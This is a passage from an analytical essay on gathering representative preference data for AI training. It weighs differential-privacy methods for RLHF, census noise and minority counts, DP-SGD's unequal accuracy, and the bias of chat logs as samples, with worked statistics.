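At an epsilon of 9, the chance that a given label changes is already below one in 2,000, so fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels would change on average. At 16, the chance that even one label in the whole set changes is only about one in 2,000. The winning model almost certainly trained on the same labels as the model without noise, so the small difference between them is not evidence about privacy. At an epsilon of 1, by contrast, the method changes 52% of four-option labels.

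A second test gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost at stronger privacy settings. It measured how closely the model's answers matched published distributions of opinion in different countries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.686, and training without noise raised this to 0.843. With randomized response, the score was 0.748 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.836 at 5, so training kept about two-fifths of its benefit at the stronger setting and nearly all of it at the weaker one.

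The poor result for noisy gradients is harder to generalise because the training items covered only about 75 distinct questions, and noise in gradients does the most damage when there are few examples to average.

The epsilons in this study also apply to different things. The aggregation method picks a label at random, with popular answers much more likely, and its epsilon limits the influence of one respondent's answer to one question. For randomized response, epsilon covers the median answer of a whole group. The aggregation method had a higher error largely because it favours the most common answer, which made a worse label than the median even without noise.

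The median already protects individual respondents, so the flips mainly hide the group's opinion, which is what the developer was trying to learn. They also hide it poorly, because each question appears 20 times with separate flips. At an epsilon of 1, a four-option label stays the same 48% of the time and changes to each of the wrong options about 17% of the time, so anyone who saw all 20 noisy copies could usually identify the true label. Across those copies, the formal privacy guarantee for the group's answer has an epsilon of 20.

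The formal limit for a respondent is weaker still. Qi and colleagues note that it equals epsilon multiplied by the number of records that depend on the person. At an epsilon of 1 per label, the limit is 1,500 for someone whose answers affect all 1,500 training items. The researchers argue that the gap matters less in practice because the records carry no identities, and they leave respondent-level protection to future work. The use of medians, rather than the noise, probably protected respondents in this study well.

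### Costs that no method can avoid

If noise enters each label before the developer sees it, no clever training method can get rid of the cost. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study RLHF on labels that randomized response has flipped. They measure how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, counting both its reward and the penalty for moving away from its starting point. With $n$ flipped labels, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

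$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2\,n}.$$

The $n$ flipped labels are therefore about as informative as $(2p-1)^2 n$ true ones, the same ratio as in the county survey. Wu and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which, for epsilon up to 1, no method that protects labels locally can do substantially better. Replacing randomized response with another local method therefore wouldn't substantially reduce the 4.7 flipped labels needed to match each true one. A developer can only collect more labels, accept weaker privacy or find someone people trust to hold their true labels.

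The method was tested on 38,821 comparisons with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 53.8%. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noisy labels together carried only about as much information as 97 labels without noise. Training did not help, and the win rate was 53.0%. The win rate rose to 55.4% at an epsilon of 0.5 and 60.7% at an epsilon of 2.

Ordinary DPO reached 70.4%, but the noise probably explains only part of that gap. At an epsilon of 2, the noisy labels were still equivalent to about 22,500 true ones, and DPO is a different training method from the one Wu and colleagues used. They attribute the gap to both the noise and their method's deliberately cautious reward estimates. Running their method without noise would have separated the two effects, but they didn't do this.

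With a trusted holder, the theory is much more encouraging, even for whole records. Cho and Sun study a reward model with $d$ adjustable parameters and $n$ records, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data. Privacy adds only the second term, which is smaller by a factor of $n\varepsilon^2$. With 32,000 records, that factor is 32,000 at an epsilon of 1 and still 320 at 0.1. Once there are enough records, no method that protects whole records can do much better. Local noise multiplies the data a developer needs, however large the dataset, whereas the error from central noise shrinks relative to the ordinary error as the dataset grows.

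This is consistent with the failure of DP-SGD on large models, because the proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, so training only has to find the weights. To match this assumption, Cho and Sun freeze a language model and use DP-SGD to train a single layer on top of it to predict people's choices. To answer a question, the original model writes several answers and the private reward model picks the best one. Since only the reward model was trained on private data, generating and choosing answers adds nothing to epsilon.

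On 32,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' dataset, the reward model predicted people's choices correctly 58.9% of the time at an epsilon of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2. Two methods that trained the language model itself with noise scored between 51.9% and 53.0%. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the two methods ended without a private reward model and were scored instead on how often the language model gave the preferred answer a higher total probability. That measure tends to favour short answers. There is also no score without noise. But quadrupling epsilon improved the result by less than a percentage point, which suggests that noise was not the main limit on accuracy. Cho and Sun think the main limit was the frozen features.

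In simulations, they could calculate the best possible result. With 1,000 records, an epsilon of 1 and a strict limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, their method missed 43% of the possible improvement. DPO with noisy gradients ended almost five times as far from the best result as the untrained model, so training made the model worse. With a looser limit, the two methods performed about equally well, and with the loosest limit and only 100 records, noisy DPO did better.

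Picking among several answers also takes extra computation each time the model is used, because the model has to write all of them. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. When the reward model chose from two or four answers, its pick contained an invented number. With eight or more, it picked a refusal.

### From one label to one person

Most of these guarantees cover a single label or record, and people usually contribute more than one. Under randomized response at an epsilon of 1 per label, someone who gives 50 labels has a total epsilon of up to 50. Their choices could then make a result about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely, which is no meaningful limit. For each of the 20 or so workers who produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data, the total would have been about 6,500.

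The large total reflects a real weakness. Suppose the nurse judges 50 pairs of answers about strikes and prefers the union's side every time. An attacker who sees the labels after random flipping can't be sure of any single choice. But about 37 of the 50 labels will still favour the union, so an attacker who guesses her sympathies from the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

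The developer could keep her total epsilon at 1 by splitting it among her 50 labels. But if the labels all concern the same question, her reports together would be worth only about 0.005 of a true label. A single report with the full epsilon of 1 is worth 0.21, so the developer would learn about 40 times as much by asking her only once. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally. With randomized response, the error grows with the square root of the number of labels per person, even though more data should reduce it.

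Their own method, which averages each person's contributions, does benefit from extra labels. It first checks whether most people's averages lie close together. If they do, one person can't shift the overall average far, so a little noise is enough to hide any one person's contributions. If they don't, training stops. The method also tends to drop people whose averages lie far from the rest, which could exclude the minorities a representative dataset is supposed to include.

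Zhang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 people. At a person-level epsilon of 8, the trained model's summaries won 63% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, against those of the model before preference training. At an epsilon of 3, this fell to 39%, so preference training with that much noise made the summaries worse. The other person-level methods they tested also scored below 50% at an epsilon of 3. An epsilon of 8 lets one person's labels make a result nearly 3,000 times as likely, so no setting in this test was both useful and strongly private.

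Zhang and colleagues don't protect prompts. Cho and Sun do, but only at the level of individual records, and Jiang and colleagues list person-level protection as future work.

Developers can protect each person's privacy with less noise if they spread the labelling across more people. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much noise their method needs when the total number of labels stays fixed. At an epsilon of 3, the noise was 0.14 on their scale with five labels per person and 0.46 with 50. The standard person-level version of DP-SGD needed 0.73 and 1.18 respectively. At an epsilon of 1 with 50 labels per person, both methods needed about 2.4. A developer who can pay for 90,000 labels would therefore need much less noise if 18,000 people gave five each than if 1,800 gave 50. Recruitment would cost more, but the larger group would also be easier to match to a population.

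## Do small groups lose most from privacy protection?

PrivDPO's loss of one to three percentage points is an average over all the choices in the test. The loss could be much larger for Quakers, or for people who speak a minority dialect. Such people are the most important to include in a representative dataset, and they are also the easiest to identify. The census attack, for example, revealed the most about residents who differed from their neighbours. Small groups therefore gain the most from privacy protection. How much accuracy they lose depends mainly on how many of them answer and where the developer adds the noise.

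### A majority among 200 people

Suppose a random sample of 200 Quakers answer the question about assisted dying, and 60% want the chatbot to discuss it. Even without noise, this figure has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 3.5 percentage points, because a different sample of Quakers might have answered differently.

Now suppose each person's device flips the answer at random, with an epsilon of 1, and the developer corrects for the flips. By the formula for randomized response, the standard error becomes

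$$\frac{1}{0.462}\sqrt{\frac{0.546\times0.454}{200}}\approx 0.076,$$

or 7.6 points. The 95% margin of error is then about 15 points, so the developer can't distinguish a 60% majority from an even split. About one such survey in ten would show a majority against.

If a trusted holder adds noise to the count instead, the noise typically shifts the result by only 0.7 points. The table gives the total standard error for groups of different sizes, with 60% in favour and an epsilon of 1:

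| People who answer | No noise | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 21 points | 34 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 200,000 | 0.11 points | 0.11 points | 0.24 points |

Local noise roughly doubles the error at every group size. The error is still tolerable in a group of 200,000, but in a group of 200 it hides which side has the majority. Central noise becomes a serious problem only in very small groups. The aggregation method Qi and colleagues tested on survey answers behaves similarly. With an epsilon of 1 and two options, it picks the majority answer 73% of the time if ten people split six to four, and practically always if 200 people split 120 to 80.

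These figures assume that the developer knows who the Quakers are. If religion is also secret, and each device may randomly flip its user's answer to "Are you a Quaker?", small groups fare much worse. In a population of 200,000 with 200 Quakers, an epsilon of 1 would produce about 146 true reports of being a Quaker and 54,000 false ones. Someone therefore usually has to hold an accurate list of a small group's members to find out what the group thinks.

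### Minorities in the early census files

The Census Bureau adds noise centrally, which is the more favourable arrangement, and its tables show how this affects real minorities. Many of the alarming results come from test files of 2010 data that the Bureau released while it was still changing the 2020 system.

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared population counts in the April 2021 test file with the official 2010 counts in thousands of voting precincts. It also modelled how the errors varied with each precinct's racial mix, party vote, turnout and density. The average precinct was off by 18 people, or about 1%. The test file's counts tended to be too low in precincts with both white and non-white residents, and too high in those where nearly everyone belonged to one group.

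The model explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the errors, so most of the error did not follow this pattern. But systematic errors may not cancel when a mapmaker combines precincts into a district, as random errors mostly do. The average congressional district in the study changed by 308 people, while two districts around Philadelphia changed by an average of 2,151. When Kenny and colleagues reanalysed a voting-rights case, the noisy data led them to underestimate the number of minority voters and produced fewer majority-minority districts. They partly blamed the Bureau's accuracy target, which applied to the count of the largest racial group in each area.

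Other early evidence was more reassuring. *Census TopDown*, which used reconstructed records from Texas, found that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, in which voters of different races tend to support different candidates.

In 2020, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery warned that noise could also change how researchers understood health disparities. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population, so an error in the population count distorts it. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, an article on US health privacy rules, gives two examples that appear to come from their study. In McCulloch County, Texas, the noisy data would have raised the calculated death rate among Black residents by about a third. In Clarke County, Virginia, they would have lowered the rate among Hispanic residents by about 18%. The rates for white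 residents in both counties would have barely changed.

We can't tell from two counties how common such errors were. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2023) used three test files to study premature deaths by census tract in Massachusetts and Georgia. The overall patterns of inequality by race and poverty were still visible despite the noise. A researcher comparing Black and white death rates across a state could therefore probably rely on the data, even though a health officer in McCulloch County could have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

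### The final settings and the published tables

The Bureau changed its system after the April 2021 file. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) tested the final settings, again on 2010 data. The researchers couldn't see the true counts by race because the official 2010 tables contain swapped records. But the Bureau had by then released the noisy counts from before its correction step, and the errors in those counts average out to zero. The researchers estimated the errors of both methods by comparing the noisy counts with the corrected and the swapped counts across thousands of areas.

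Areas that were 30% to 70% non-white still lost people, but only about one to three each on average. The pattern disappeared in census tracts, which the system measures directly, but remained in areas it doesn't measure directly, such as voting precincts.

In a typical block, the count of a racial group was off by about three people. The median inhabited block had only 23 residents, so the error could exceed the size of a small group. Swapping produced errors of about the same size. In the largest towns and cities, it also tended to overstate the number of white people and understate the numbers of Hispanic, Black and Asian people. The final system therefore seems to have left minority counts about as unreliable as they were under swapping, although few users had known about the earlier errors.

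Kenny and colleagues warn that their averages could hide larger biases in particular places. Some places also seem to get similar errors each time the system runs. When the Bureau ran it twice on the same data, the two sets of errors in towns' populations had a correlation of 0.57.

None of this evidence directly measures error in the published 2020 tables. The exact 2020 counts are confidential, so outsiders can spot impossible figures but can't easily measure the error for each group. For *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a National Academies panel reviewed the published files and found some blocks listed with residents but only vacant homes. The panel concluded that the new protections had delayed releases, reduced the available detail and harmed the quality of some data.

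For large districts, the remaining errors seem tolerable. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, tested millions of computer-generated maps of state legislative districts on the 2010 version of the final data. They found that sharp legal limits can amplify the effect of the noise, since a small error can push a district over the limit. But, at least for state legislatures, they found no support for Alabama's claim that the noise stops states from drawing fair lines. Ruggles, a longtime critic of the method, told The Center Square, a news service, that the noise had left the 2020 data "virtually unaffected".

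### Rural places gained people

People in small places are another kind of minority. A November 2025 analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found that noise tends to raise rural population counts and lower urban ones, according to The Center Square. The news report gives no figures and doesn't identify the data used.

Test files had already shown this pattern. NCSL's *Differential Privacy Action Alert* (2020) predicted it for the version the Bureau was then proposing. In *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), a National Academies workshop report, a researcher from Alaska described how an early file had put people in villages that had been empty for decades. *Census Differential Privacy Exploration*, by the mapping software company Caliper, calculated that noise would have moved 826,661 people, about 0.3% of the population, from urban to rural blocks in the 2010 data.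 Caliper doesn't identify the version of the system it tested.

The Bureau's correction step determines the direction of the error by shifting people from large blocks to nearly empty ones. Kenny and colleagues found that even under the final settings, the smallest blocks gained two or three people on average, while large blocks lost some.

The census evidence suggests that noise can inflate the counts of small populations as well as erase them. A village may gain residents on paper while a minority within it disappears from the data. In a 2020 alert, NCSL warned that the counts of smaller groups could either rise or vanish.

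### Unequal accuracy in private training

Private training can also affect groups unequally, because of how DP-SGD limits each example's influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with a small model that recognised handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data to 500 and kept the usual thousands of each other digit. Without privacy, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of about 6, it recognised 98% of twos but only 77% of eights.

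The limit on gradients was part of the cause. A model learns common examples quickly, and they then produce only small changes to its parameters. Rare examples would keep producing large changes, but DP-SGD cuts these down to its limit. Noise then hid much of what remained, because a batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. With the limit but no noise, the model still reached 93% accuracy on eights, so most of the damage came from combining the two.

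Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that models trained with privacy protection lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter ones, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in standard English. In both tests the smaller group made up less than 2% of the training data. A private language model trained on Reddit posts tended to predict the most popular words, which suited users with very small vocabularies.

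Later work confirmed the effect but found exceptions. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for a rare class and by seven for common ones. But on an income dataset, women did not always lose more accuracy than men, even though they were the smaller group. The loss depends on how hard a group's data are to learn as well as on the group's size.

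Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the claim that the gap disappears if developers choose settings for private training instead of reusing those that work without privacy. On data about income, bar exams, re-arrest, employment, faces and digits, mostly at an epsilon of 5, settings chosen this way often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably close the gap. Trying different settings on private data uses some of the privacy budget. A version of DP-SGD designed to reduce the gap also depended heavily on its settings.

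Another method, PATE, may do less harm. The developer trains many models on separate parts of the private data, has them vote on labels, adds noise to the votes, and trains a new model on the resulting labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of privacy and fairness in machine learning, describes a study in which PATE also affected groups unequally, but less so than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. DP-SGD gives everyone the same formal limit, but people whose data have little influence on the model are better protected than it requires. Unusual examples have more influence, so they get less of this extra protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that, in a model that predicted gender from faces, the average epsilon was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy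 than for the one with the highest.

### Small groups in reward models

These experiments used models that classify images and text or predict the next word. Little is known about whether private preference training has the same effect. Jiang and colleagues, like Cho and Sun, ran their main tests on comparisons from Bai and colleagues, which lack profiles of the raters, so those tests can't show whether any group lost more than another.

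PrivDPO may avoid part of the problem, because it adds noise only to a number that depends on the label and doesn't shrink the gradients of unusual examples. Small groups would still have fewer labels over which to average the noise. A developer could test this on PRISM or Community Alignment, which both record who the raters are.

A standard reward model can fail a minority even without noise added for privacy. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A and the other 10%, all from one religious group, prefer B. A single reward model gives A the higher score, and the language model learns to write answers like A for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) varied the proportions of two groups of users with different preferences and found that a single reward model failed to capture the minority's preferences.

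Separate reward models for different sets of preferences can help. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled, noise-free setting in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Separate models make privacy harder, though, because each one learns from fewer people. In Cho and Sun's formula for central noise, the ordinary error is proportional to $1/n$ and the privacy error to $1/n^2$. A group with 200 records instead of 32,000 would have 160 times the ordinary error and 25,600 times the privacy error. Leaving out constants, the privacy error would still be much smaller than the ordinary error at an epsilon of 1, and about half its size at 0.1. In theory, then, a trusted holder could train a private reward model for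 a fairly small group, but the model would have to be simple, since it couldn't learn much from 200 records even without noise.

### Coarsening and swapping

Publishing less detail can misrepresent a small group more than adding noise does. Suppose 60% of the 200 Quakers want the chatbot to discuss assisted dying, compared with 30% of 1,800 other Christians. If the developer combines the two groups into one category, the published figure is 33%. That figure is exact, but a reader who took it as the Quakers' view would be off by 27 points and would think most of them were opposed. Central noise at an epsilon of 1 would typically shift the Quakers' own figure by less than one point.

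Small places face the same problem under the 2026 order banning noise from official statistics. Jarosz told Michigan Public that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, from the health policy centre Georgetown CCF, argues that detailed data often can't be published without noise.

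The 2020 census only partly supports this, because its detailed tables on race and ethnicity covered more small groups than in 2010 but gave much less information about each. They included groups with as few as 22 people in an area, while the minimum in 2010 was 100. But the National Academies panel notes that the Bureau published only two such tables for the 2020 file on people, compared with 61 for census tracts in 2010.

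Swapping keeps a small group in the data but puts some of its members in the wrong place. Quinterno gives the example of a block with one Asian American household. The Bureau could swap it with a household in the next block that is identical except for race. This would hide the family and leave the town's totals unchanged, but the race figures for both blocks would be wrong. A planner deciding where to send a Vietnamese-speaking nurse could then choose the wrong street.

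For preference data, swapping would preserve the national figure for Quakers and distort only the regional ones. This would be useful if the developer needed regional results. Otherwise, leaving out people's locations would protect them better without making any figure less accurate.

The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), a US civil-rights organisation, defends differential privacy while accepting that it trades some usefulness for confidentiality. That seems reasonable for census data on minorities, since coarsening could remove them from the tables and swapping produced errors of similar size to those from differential privacy. The argument is weaker for local noise in a small survey.

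### What the remedies cost small groups

The simplest remedy is to recruit more members of the group. With local noise at an epsilon of 1, about 970 Quakers would give the same precision as 200 without noise. Each person's answer keeps the same formal protection, but the developer has to find the extra people and record their religion.

Oversampling also reduces the protection that comes from being left out of a survey. If an analysis with an epsilon of 1 uses a secret random sample of one person in 1,000, its epsilon for the whole population is about 0.002. If the sample includes half of a small group, the epsilon for that group is about 0.62. A group with only 200 members can't be oversampled in this way.

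The developer could instead give the small group a larger privacy budget. With local noise, raising epsilon from 1 to 2.7 would reduce the standard error for a group of 200 people from 7.6 points to 4.0. But each device would then report the true answer 94% of the time instead of 73%, so members of the group would have much less deniability than everyone else. The Census Bureau made a similar trade for tribal areas, which made their counts more accurate but used budget that could have gone to other figures or to stronger privacy.

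Counting the group's records several times during training has the same drawback. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that this can't simply be combined with DP-SGD, because the usual guarantee no longer holds for the repeated records. If each Quaker's record counts five times, each Quaker can influence the model up to five times as much. The developer must then add about five times the noise or accept weaker privacy for Quakers. Some other repairs set a separate gradient limit for each group, which requires data on each person's group membership.

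A cheaper remedy is to ask small groups fewer questions. Suppose a trusted holder surveys 200 Quakers and keeps each person's total epsilon at 1. With one question, the noise typically shifts the result by about 0.7 points. If the holder divides the epsilon equally among ten questions, the noise typically shifts each result by about seven points, and the total error on each is about as large as it would be for one question with local noise. A developer could still learn privately whether most Quakers want a chatbot to discuss assisted dying, but not what they think about a hundred issues.

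## Do large records of behaviour represent people better than small surveys?

Noise added to protect privacy distorts the largest datasets least, and the largest datasets on what people want from AI are chat logs. A company with millions of users could protect each of them with an amount of noise that would ruin a survey of 200 Quakers. This helps only if the logs describe the right people and show what those people value. Otherwise, a company that collects more chats gathers more private information while learning little about the values it set out to study.

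### The error in a sample that nobody drew at random

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a country's $N$ adults hold some view, and has data on $n$ of them. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error is always the product of three factors. If $\bar Y_n$ is the share among people in the data and $\bar Y_N$ is the true share,

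$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N \;=\; \rho\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\times\;\sigma .$$

The first factor, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the view. It is positive if people who hold the view are more likely to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the data, and falls to zero when the data cover everybody. The last factor, $\sigma$, measures how much people differ. It is zero if everyone agrees, and reaches 0.5 on a yes-or-no question that splits the country in half. The formula assumes that the data record people's views correctly, but assumes nothing else about how the data arose.

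In a random sample, people's views don't affect whether they are included, so $\rho$ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is small enough to cancel out the size of the population, which is why 1,000 random people can describe a country of any size. Meng compares a random sample to a spoonful of well-stirred soup, which tastes like the whole pot however big the pot is. Chatbot users choose to sign up, so they are not a random sample of the population.

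Meng also calculates how large a random sample would have the same typical error as a given dataset. Leaving out a tiny correction, the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

### What 2.5 million users are worth

A chatbot might have 2.5 million users in a country of 250 million adults, half of whom think chatbots should discuss assisted dying. If the correlation between using the chatbot and holding this view were 0.005, which is very weak, about 10.5 in every 1,000 adults who hold the view would use the chatbot, compared with 9.5 in every 1,000 of the rest.

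The middle factor is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95, so the error is $0.005\times9.95\times0.5$, or 2.5 percentage points. The company would find 52.5% in favour instead of 50%. Even if it knew the exact opinion of all 2.5 million of its users, its estimate for the country would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people, which has a typical error of the same size.

The company would also be far too confident. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For 2.5 million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the real error is 40 times that.

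A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng estimated one of about −0.005 from a large survey before the 2016 US election. It was negative because Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He calculated that with such a correlation, 2.3 million answers would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 400 random answers.

The figure of 400 does not depend on the size of the country. In a town of 250,000 adults, a chatbot with 2,500 users and the same correlation would also be about as informative as a random sample of 400 people. Having 2.5 million users instead of 2,500 does not help if they are still 1% of the population and still differ from it in the same way.

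Coverage helps when it is nearly complete. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that a sample of 99% of a population has almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased, but warns against expecting the same from data that are merely big. With a correlation of 0.005, a sample of 99% of the adults in the example would be as accurate as a random sample of nearly four million.

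Records covering half the population can still represent it poorly if users and non-users disagree. In Meng's formula, the error equals the share of people missing from the data multiplied by the gap between the two groups. If 49% of adults use chatbots, and 60% of them hold some view compared with 70% of non-users, the logs are off by 51% of ten points, or 5.1 points. A random sample of about 90 people would be about as accurate. Gaps of that size are plausible, since the Anthropic Public Record found a larger gap between non-users and people who use AI at work every day on the question of job losses.

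### A survey of 250,000 people a week

Researchers can seldom measure this kind of error, because they would need to know the truth. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a paper in *Nature* with Meng among its authors, compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose:

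| Survey | Typical number of answers | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points |

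By April 2021, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A random sample of nine people is typically off by about 17 points when opinion is evenly split. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and had essentially no chance of containing it.

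A biased dataset can also get comparisons wrong. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's, though by May it agreed fairly well. The survey also overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Developers who want to use chat logs to compare regions or track opinion over time therefore can't assume that the bias will cancel out.

The 17-point error doesn't predict how far off chatbot records would be, because Facebook users could ignore the invitation, and most did, whereas every chatbot user leaves a record. The CDC's count had errors too, but Bradley and colleagues found that plausible ones didn't change the result. Small surveys aren't always accurate either. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC's figure. Axios-Ipsos did better because of how it recruited, which included supplying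 tablets and internet access to people who had none at home.

This also matters for surveys of consenting people, because most of the panels AI researchers use are made up of volunteers. If the Public Record's panel members differ by 2.5 points on some question from otherwise similar Americans, its 52,000 answers estimate Americans' views on that question no more accurately than 400 answers from randomly chosen people would. A developer who can afford to survey 50,000 volunteers might learn more from 2,000 people recruited by post.

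### Who uses chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center ran in February 2026. It found that 49% ever use chatbots, and that use varies a great deal with age and income:

| Group | Share who ever use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
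| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| White | 46% |
| Black | 49% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |
| Republicans and those who lean that way | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean that way | 50% |

Users may therefore match the country well on a question that divides people by party but badly on one about care homes. It is also hard to predict which way the logs will be biased, because chatbots attract both adults under 30, who are the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%), and people with higher incomes, who are less likely than others to expect this (33%).

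The age gap in ChatGPT use is narrowing. According to the appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those over 65 to have used it in 2023, and about three times as likely in 2026. But no company has the records of all chatbot users. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, Gemini about a quarter, and Claude a tenth or fewer.

Chat logs leave out many of the people most likely to object to a company studying them, so a developer can't use the logs to find out how common the objection is. This gap may not narrow by itself. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 54% of non-users said a major reason they don't use chatbots is worry about how companies will use their personal information. They make up more than a quarter of all American adults.

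A random sample of logged chats also mostly describes heavy users. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, and another quarter use them less often. Someone who starts five chats a day produces about 150 a month, while someone who starts one a week produces about four. Gottfried and colleagues found that 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women, although nearly equal shares use them at all. The company can fix this imbalance by sampling one chat per account, if it records which chats came from the same account.

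### When weighting helps

As with survey panels, weighting works only if users and non-users of the same kind think alike. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, and 60% of the younger half use a chatbot, compared with 30% of the older half. If 40% of younger people and 60% of older people support a view, overall support is 50%. Two-thirds of users are young, so if users think like non-users their age, the unweighted figure from the logs is about 47%. Giving older users more weight brings it back to 50%.

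Now suppose that older people who use chatbots differ from other older people, and only 50% of them hold the view. The raw figure is 43% and the weighted one is 45%. Weighting has removed about a quarter of the error, and the company could not detect the rest from its logs. Meng makes the general point that nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people outside it.

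The vaccine surveys show that weighting can help but isn't always enough. The Facebook survey didn't weight for education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. They were also less likely to have had a vaccine, so weighting for education would have helped. But the Household Pulse did weight for education, race, age and sex, and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey, which had better recruitment, by only age and gender. It then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time.

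Weighting chat logs also requires a profile of each user, which makes the logs more invasive. The company would still need a separate survey of non-users to check whether the weights worked.

Such a survey could provide most of the information in a combined estimate. Suppose the company's records of 2.5 million users give an estimate as accurate as one from 400 random people, and the company also surveys 1,000 people chosen at random. The survey would have 0.04% of the influence on the result if the company pooled all the records, but about 71% if it weighted the two estimates by their accuracy.

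### Potato chips and long sessions

Even if the logs covered every adult, a developer would have to infer their values from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, concluding that the guest loves them, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

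Their model applies this to people scrolling through posts or videos. Each item takes up time worth $W$. While the user is still getting something out of the session, an item is worth $\bar v$ on average. After each one, there is a probability $q$ that the user would benefit from another. There is also a probability $p$ that the item is so tempting that the user moves on to the next without thinking, whether or not it will do them any good. In the basic version of the model, the average session contains

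$$\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

items, and the user's net benefit is

$$\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{p\,W}{1-p}.$$

With invented values of 2 for $\bar v$ and 1 for $W$, this gives:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, not tempting | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Equally useful, more tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Equally useful, very tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
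| More useful, not tempting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees only session length would count the last two rows as similar successes. If it then raised $p$ to 0.9, the average session would last 14 items and leave the user worse off. Users who foresaw this would stay away, so engagement would rise steadily and then collapse.

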